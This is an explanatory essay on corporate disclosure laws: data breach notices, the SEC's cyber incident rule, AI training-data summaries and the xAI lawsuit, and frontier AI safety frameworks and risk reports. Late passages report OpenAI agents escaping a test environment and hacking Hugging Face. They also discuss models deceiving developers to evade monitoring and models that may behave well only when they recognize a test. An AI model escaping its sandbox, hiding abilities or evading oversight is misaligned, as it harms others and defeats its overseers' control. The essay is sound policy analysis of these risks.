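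The complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft. The FTC received about 248,000 in 2005, while a survey suggested there were 8.9 million victims that year. A breach law might lead more victims to complain, which would hide part of a real reduction. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper stories about identity theft, and their result held up.

The complaints covered all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet, but the published article describes the 6.1% as a reduction in theft caused by breaches. Breaches accounted for at most 35% of cases with a known cause. If the whole 6.1% fall came from breach-related theft, that theft must have fallen by about 17% or more, which would be a surprisingly large effect for laws that mainly require companies to notify people.

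Kesari studied a longer period and examined the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier trends.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Duty extends to encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
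| People can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must send notices even when it thinks the risk of harm is low | About 5% more |

Notifying a regulator seems to work better than notifying only customers, perhaps because a regulator can investigate the company and recover money for its customers. The increase in the last row is harder to interpret. People who receive too many notices may start ignoring them, but unnecessary notices may also lead more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

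These results may also explain why Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws worked no better. They counted a law as strict if it required notice whenever someone had probably acquired the data, covered all kinds of organizations and let people sue. Kesari's results suggest that the first feature can be counterproductive. The definition also left out notice to regulators, one of the two most effective provisions in his study.

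### What people and companies did next

Most people did little with the notices. Fewer than 10% of those affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring. In another study, which Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. People did little partly because very few letters specified which data the thief had taken or whom to contact for help. Ignoring a notice matters because victims tend to lose less money when they discover a theft early.

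Breaches often cost companies less than one might expect. One study found that share prices fell by about 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the drop didn't last. In 2007, the retailer TJX disclosed a breach involving more than 47 million customer records. It reported costs of $178 million from the breach, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Researchers disagree about whether the laws led companies to protect data better. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant decrease, and also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

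Breach counts are a poor measure of whether these laws improve security, because mandatory reporting will raise the count even if security stays the same, which could hide a real improvement. The evidence on executives and IT controls doesn't have this problem, so it gives some reason to think that companies invested more in security. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says that whether the laws are effective is "far from settled".

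### The SEC's four-day deadline

State laws protect people whose information a company holds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a separate rule to inform investors. It adopted the rule in July 2023, after guidance in 2011 and 2018 on how existing disclosure duties applied to cyberattacks (SEC, 2023). Larger listed companies had to comply from 18 December 2023 and smaller ones from June 2024, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2023).

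A company must report a *material* incident on Form 8-K, which companies use to tell investors about important events between regular reports. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Companies must consider the effects on their finances, operations, reputation, customer relationships and risk of lawsuits. No fixed sum of money or number of stolen records makes an incident material.

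JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity* (2023) explains that the report is due within four business days of when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". Suppose it finds an intruder on a Monday and decides exactly three weeks later, after working out what the intruder took, that the incident is material. It can meet the deadline by filing on the Friday of that week, 25 days after the discovery. A strict deadline from discovery would produce faster reports, but many would contain little information, and some would concern incidents that turned out to be trivial.

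The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effects on the company. The company must later amend the report to add any of this information it didn't have when it filed. It can delay the report only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Each year, companies must also describe how they manage cyber risks and who oversees this work.

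The materiality test leaves out some serious breaches because it measures importance to investors. The theft of 50,000 people's medical records could greatly harm those people but matter little to the shareholders of a company worth $500 billion. The victims would have to rely on state law or health privacy rules to be notified.

### What the first filings contained

Many companies disclosed little about the damage in their early filings. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had read some of its executives' emails. It filed under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the new section for material incidents, but said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that other companies also reported early, gave few details and hedged about whether their incidents were material.

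In May 2024 an SEC official encouraged companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and report others elsewhere on the form, for example under the voluntary Item 8.01 (Gerding, 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). Investors could then tell which attacks a company considered material. From April 2024 to early 2025, 41 companies reported new incidents, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Six of the 15 described a material impact on their finances or results, which no company had done before April. Filings also gave more detail about the systems and data affected.

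Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues conclude in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025) that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked." They say companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable way, and appear to be devoting more resources to the problem. They want a similar rule for AI, so they have a reason to view this one favorably.

The filings support only part of this conclusion. They became more informative, but Greenberg Traurig found that companies didn't state in their amendments when they had learned the new information, so readers couldn't tell whether they had met the four-day deadline. They also usually reported that operations had resumed and that a material impact had not occurred or was unlikely. More detailed reports are useful to investors, but they don't show that companies became harder to attack.

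### Undetected, late and vague

A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and had access to some of its customers' systems for about nine months before a security firm discovered the attack in December 2020. Reporting duties can make a careless company look safer than a careful one, because a company that spends little on detection finds fewer incidents to report.

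Yahoo's security team learned in late 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company didn't tell the public until September 2016. By then it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon, which later cut the price by $350 million because of this breach and another. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of the company $35 million for misleading investors. State penalties could be much smaller. In 2009, Arizona and Arkansas capped civil penalties for breaking their notification laws at $10,000, according to Romanosky and colleagues.

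Other companies disclosed incidents in misleading terms. In October 2024 four companies agreed to pay the SEC about $7 million in total over their statements about the SolarWinds attack. Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions. Avaya had said that hackers accessed a limited number of emails, but not that they had also accessed at least 145 files. These cases relied on older rules against misleading investors. A year later the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself, after a judge had dismissed most of it.

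Reporting thresholds also leave much to the company's judgment. Some states require a notice only if the breach is likely to cause harm. Kesari's results support such a threshold, but it lets a company that wants to avoid embarrassment decide that the risk is low. Florida reduces this problem by requiring the company to send the state its written reasons for not notifying people. The SEC's rule has no similar check, so outsiders may never hear of an incident that a company wrongly considers immaterial.

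### The campaign to repeal the SEC rule

Five banking and securities trade groups want the SEC to repeal the requirements for both incident reports and annual descriptions. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they write that the annual descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them about any particular company, yet they contain details that could help attackers. The groups also complain that companies can't tell which intrusions count as a "series of related" incidents, which the rule treats as a single incident.

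The similar wording of the annual descriptions is a good reason to shorten them, but not to abolish incident reports. The groups say companies could disclose material incidents under Item 8.01 and in their regular reports. But Item 8.01 is voluntary, and the next regular report may be months away. Banks already report cyberattacks to their regulators, but those reports are confidential, so they don't help an investor decide whether to sell.

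Criminals have tried to exploit the rule too. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. Companies didn't yet have to comply with the rule, but the complaint showed how a gang might use it to pressure a victim.

In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the SEC's chair asked for ideas on how to avoid forcing companies to disclose immaterial information. The law firm Hunton expects a proposal to trim company disclosures and lists cybersecurity as a possible topic in *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would not amend the rules on annual cybersecurity descriptions. If the SEC repeals the incident-reporting requirement, state laws will still require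 companies to notify people whose data was stolen, but shareholders may not learn of an incident until the next quarterly report.

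## Summaries of the data used to train AI models

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, images, audio and video, much of it copied from the web. Authors and artists want to know whether a developer used their work, and users may want to know whether it used their messages. The EU has required developers to publish summaries of this data since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. Unlike breach notices, which go to the people whose data a company lost, these summaries are posted on websites for anyone to read. They are usually too broad for readers to tell whether the data includes anything of theirs.

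### The rules in California and the EU

California's AB 2013 covers both free and paid generative AI systems (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 3111*). Developers' summaries must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the amount of data, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law sets no minimum company size, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) warns that it may apply to businesses that modify someone else's model. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense.

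The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. In July 2025 the European Commission released a template for the summary, with set questions and ranges for reporting the size of the data.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since 2022 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market |
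| What | A "high-level summary" in any format | The Commission's template |
| Where | Developer's website | Developer's website |
| When | By January 2026, then before each release or substantial modification | New models since August 2025, older ones by August 2027 |
| Who enforces it | No named agency, probably the state attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | Probably $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |

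AB 2013 became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill first required "a description" of the data and the number of data points, then only "a high-level summary" and a general range, as industry groups objected, partly over trade secrets.

The attorney general would probably have to enforce the law through California's general ban on unfair competition. He had issued no guidance by January 2026 on how much detail a summary needs, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Private individuals can also sue, but only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, which an author would struggle to prove.

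### Looking for one book

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into levels: a description of the data, a way to check whether it includes a particular item, access to part of it, and access to all of it. The second level would let a novelist find out whether a developer trained its model on her book.

A description of the training data won't tell a novelist whether her novel was used. If the developer writes that its data may include copyrighted text, that is true whether or not her novel is included. She can't reliably find out by questioning the model either. It may have been trained on her novel but be unable to reproduce the text, or it may be able to describe the plot because it was trained on reviews. Models can also complete some passages word for word that weren't in their training data.

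An author who wants to know whether her book was used in training needs a yes-or-no answer, which Shen and colleagues call *membership access*. Even this is hard to provide reliably, because a search for exact sentences could miss a translation or a lightly altered copy, and could flag a review that quotes her first page. Someone with access to the data would also have to check the developer's answers.

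Partial access is better for learning how well the data represents different groups of people, for example, than for finding out whether it includes a particular book. Suppose the developer releases a random 1% of its documents, and the novel, if the developer used it, is one document. If the novelist thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had used her book, not finding it in the sample should lower her estimate only to about 49.7%. Full access would let her search everything, but it would also expose other people's books and personal information, and show rivals how the developer built its model.

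Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership access. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) proposed something close. As introduced, the bill would let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to give them a list of materials or notify them. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a model's training data includes their works. He pointed to the company's cooperation with news organizations such as The Associated Press (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*), but such contracts don't help a novelist who has none.

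### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. OpenAI acknowledges using "data that may be protected by copyright" but doesn't name any datasets, websites or partners. The summary gives the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

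Google published a similarly brief statement covering its generative AI across services from Search to YouTube, so readers can't tell which product used which data. Google is more open than OpenAI about personal information, saying that "some of the datasets" include it. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquired and processed data, but they judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

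Other developers will probably copy this approach. Goodwin reports that many were waiting to see what the leading companies published.

Developers disclose more under the EU template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model in seven pages. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source and identifies three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. It also names OpenAI's web crawler, GPTBot, and says that it follows instructions not to copy a site for training. A website owner can use this information to block the crawler, and ChatGPT users learn that they can opt out of having their conversations used. Neither option helps the novelist find out about past training, and she can't block a crawler from a stranger's website that has a copy of her book.

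Some of the answers are still evasive:

- Where the template calls for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and names no domain.
- Asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticks neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", then describes "broad partnerships" without naming a partner. Yet it had cited its Associated Press contract to California's lawmakers.
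- OpenAI ticks the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 11 trillion and one trained on 100 trillion would look the same.

OpenAI's two summaries also appear to give inconsistent dates. In California it says it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU it gives the period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to material that someone else had crawled, which a regulator could check by asking the company.

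### Why vagueness can pay

A developer that names its sources gives copyright owners evidence to use against it. In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first Llama model disclosed that the training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Authors who sued Meta that July cited this disclosure. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published 11 days after the suit, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written that description before the suit, but other developers could see that plaintiffs had used the earlier disclosure against Meta.

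Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure law rather than expose itself to a copyright or privacy suit. The amounts at stake in California support this. A developer with inadequate summaries for ten systems might owe $25,000 if a court counted each summary once, while Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle claims over pirated books. The gap could narrow if a court counted more violations, as the trial court did when it fined Meta for each political ad in each request.

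The EU's fines are large enough to affect whether companies comply. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, a few days before the Commission could begin imposing fines. OpenAI had released the model in December 2025, when the duty to publish already applied. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026. The threat of a fine seems to have mattered more than the duty itself, though OpenAI has not yet listed the domains.

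Developers also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because good data is expensive to find and rivals would copy a useful source. When a summary is vague, readers can't tell whether the developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding its use of pirated books. Platforms' vague explanations of their rankings have the same problem.

### What copyright suits have revealed

Lawsuits have produced much more specific information. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them in a central library. It had also bought printed books in bulk and scanned them. The judge held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was not (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*).

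The settlement that followed produced a searchable list of nearly 500,000 works for which Anthropic would pay. This came close to letting authors check whether their books had been used for training. Anthropic had downloaded the listed books, but it hadn't necessarily trained a model on all of them. The list also left out books that did not meet the settlement's conditions, such as timely copyright registration.

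In the suit against Meta, court papers showed that employees had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library. The judge still ruled that training on the authors' works was fair use, and 13 authors have asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. An author who proves that a developer used her book may therefore get nothing for it.

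Courts can also order disclosure that the public never sees. Authors suing OpenAI won the right to inspect its training data, but a protective order limits what they can reveal. Litigation mostly helps people who already have some evidence, since a court may dismiss a suit based only on suspicion. Kochetkov notes that the published summary is the only routine source of information for rightsholders in the EU, which makes the missing domain names more serious.

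### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted what it calls a "high-level, limited disclosure", in case the law survived. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to block enforcement on three grounds.

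First, xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. It gives the example of legal data, which many developers would get from the courts' own websites. A developer that found a less obvious source would have an advantage until its rivals learned of it. Second, xAI argues that the law compels speech and should face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. It says consumers care how well a model performs, not what went into it. Third, it calls the law unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be.

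Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a full account of the ruling. On xAI's trade secret claim, the judge found that the company had described the industry in general without showing that its own datasets or methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". On xAI's claim that the law was vague, he noted that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

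The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal held that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He rejected the idea that no consumer could use the information, but said the evidence on whether the law went further than necessary was still limited. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

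xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that had sided with X over California's content-moderation reports in 2024. Its brief called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The state replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It has the better of this comparison, since the size and origin of a dataset are much less contentious than a definition of hate speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of the law, which argues that the public needs this information and that the burden on xAI's speech appears modest.

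The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish their training-data summaries. The judges are deciding only whether to block AB 2013 while the case continues, but their reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court applies strict scrutiny and AB 2013 fails.

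xAI's trade-secret claim is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without apparent difficulty. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI will have to show why its own would give away more. The company's best argument here is that the law covers models released since 2022, before developers knew they would have to disclose anything about them.

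California has defended AB 2013 partly by saying that it requires only high-level descriptions. This argument may succeed in court, but it would make it harder for the state to claim later that OpenAI's 300-word description is inadequate.

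## Safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports from frontier AI developers

A training-data summary describes what went into an AI model. Governments also want to know what the finished model can do and whether its developer can control it, because a very capable model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks by itself or evade the people supervising it. For several years developers decided how much to publish about these dangers. Laws in the EU and California now require some disclosure, and laws in New York and Illinois will from January 2027.

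### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House to publish a report on the abilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a developer will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model turns out to have it.

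Most of the leading developers published frameworks. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. xAI finished the framework in August 2025, about three months after its own target date.

Reports on individual models were less dependable. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report the following month. Even if Google's and OpenAI's explanations were sincere, a promise to report on significant models has little force when the company decides which models qualify and when they count as released. In August, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its promise,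 but they could not enforce it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much each developer discloses about its main model, using 100 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover how the developer built the model (including the data, labor and computing power), what the model can do, and how people use it. A developer gets a point for each question that its disclosures answer well enough, and can dispute its score before publication.

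| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The average rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers made many of the questions harder and added several companies that disclose little, so that year's drop overstates the decline in disclosure. Harder questions don't easily explain the change in rankings, though. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

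The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM 95 out of 100 and Anthropic 46, but a high score isn't evidence of safety. Most of the questions have little to do with catastrophic risks, and the researchers can't check whether a company's answers are true.

### How SB 53 works

California lawmakers first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, or 30% for repeated violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then turned a smaller bill into a transparency measure, using advice from an expert group Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Technology industry lobbying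 also weakened that bill, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

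A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages dangers from using the model internally. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

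A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

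A release means making the model available to outsiders, so a company can use its most powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. To address this, the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the public doesn't see them.

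Developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
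- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

This leaves out events that most people would call serious. Suppose a model breaks into a bank's computers without anyone telling it to and causes $200 million of damage. The developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because nobody is hurt, the damage is well below $1 billion, and the model hasn't deceived the developer.

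Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures, and SB 53 bans retaliation against those who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not reports to journalists.

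The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

The bigger weakness is that each company writes the rules it must follow. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company that promises to stop training a dangerous model breaks the law if it continues, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures." The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to keep current tests out of the statute, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of tests entirely to the companies.

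### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The act still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

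Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry's campaign against SB 315.

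An Illinois auditor will check whether a company keeps its commitments, but not whether those commitments are adequate. The first DSA audits had the same limitation, because auditors often judged platforms by the platforms' own definitions. Illinois's audits will probably catch a developer that skips a test it committed to run, but they are less likely to catch the omission if the developer never committed to the test.

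The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties are separate from OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT under the DSA, which cover the service people use rather than the model behind it.

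A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but must publish summaries of these only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

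| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework, report at release | Framework, report at release | Framework, report at release | Training-data summary, sometimes summaries of the framework and model report |
| What the regulator receives privately | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework and model report, incident reports |
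| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |

The AI Office therefore learns much more than California does, but the public has a stronger right to information in California. One advantage of the EU's arrangement is that a developer can describe a dangerous ability candidly to a regulator without describing it to criminals. The DSA cases also showed how useful full reports are to a regulator that can demand the evidence behind them. But outside experts can't correct a report they never see, and the AI Office may struggle to hire people who know as much about the models as the developers do.

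The state laws may not last. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law mainly changed the frameworks' legal status, because a developer can now face a penalty for breaking the one it published.

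In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The group argued that this rating meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't.

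Whichever reading is right, a company was able to defend itself by pointing to ambiguity in a framework it had written. SB 53 also excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

Anthropic also reduced its exposure by writing a "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments in detail. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the framework as weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on internal use (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

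A company may be more willing to adopt an ambitious policy if it can change it quickly. But if that policy is separate from the framework the law requires, the company can weaken it without breaking the law, and the duty to justify changes within 30 days may not apply. Keeping the two separate is a predictable response to a law that lets companies choose their own commitments and penalizes them for breaking those commitments.

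AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have covered some cases in which a model acted on its own initiative, even if nobody had been hurt, as long as they demonstrably increased the risk of a major disaster. The Hugging Face hack might not have qualified, but OpenAI would have had a harder time assuming that it didn't.

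The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), and will not identify companies. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law.

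*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a critical first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. It says California must improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Several of the paper's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but also have an interest in it. Judging by the evidence from 2026, the state has largely trusted the companies and done little visible checking of their claims.

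### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic makes its most detailed disclosures under its voluntary policy, which commits it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The second report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

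Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from several claims, which in simplified form are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from Anthropic.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
4. Some models may behave badly only in particular situations, but the expected harm from this is low.
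5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably, or at least might well, stop it.

Readers can use this structure to find the weakest point in the argument. For example, the third claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which is weaker evidence if new models differ from them. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass the assessments that support the claim.

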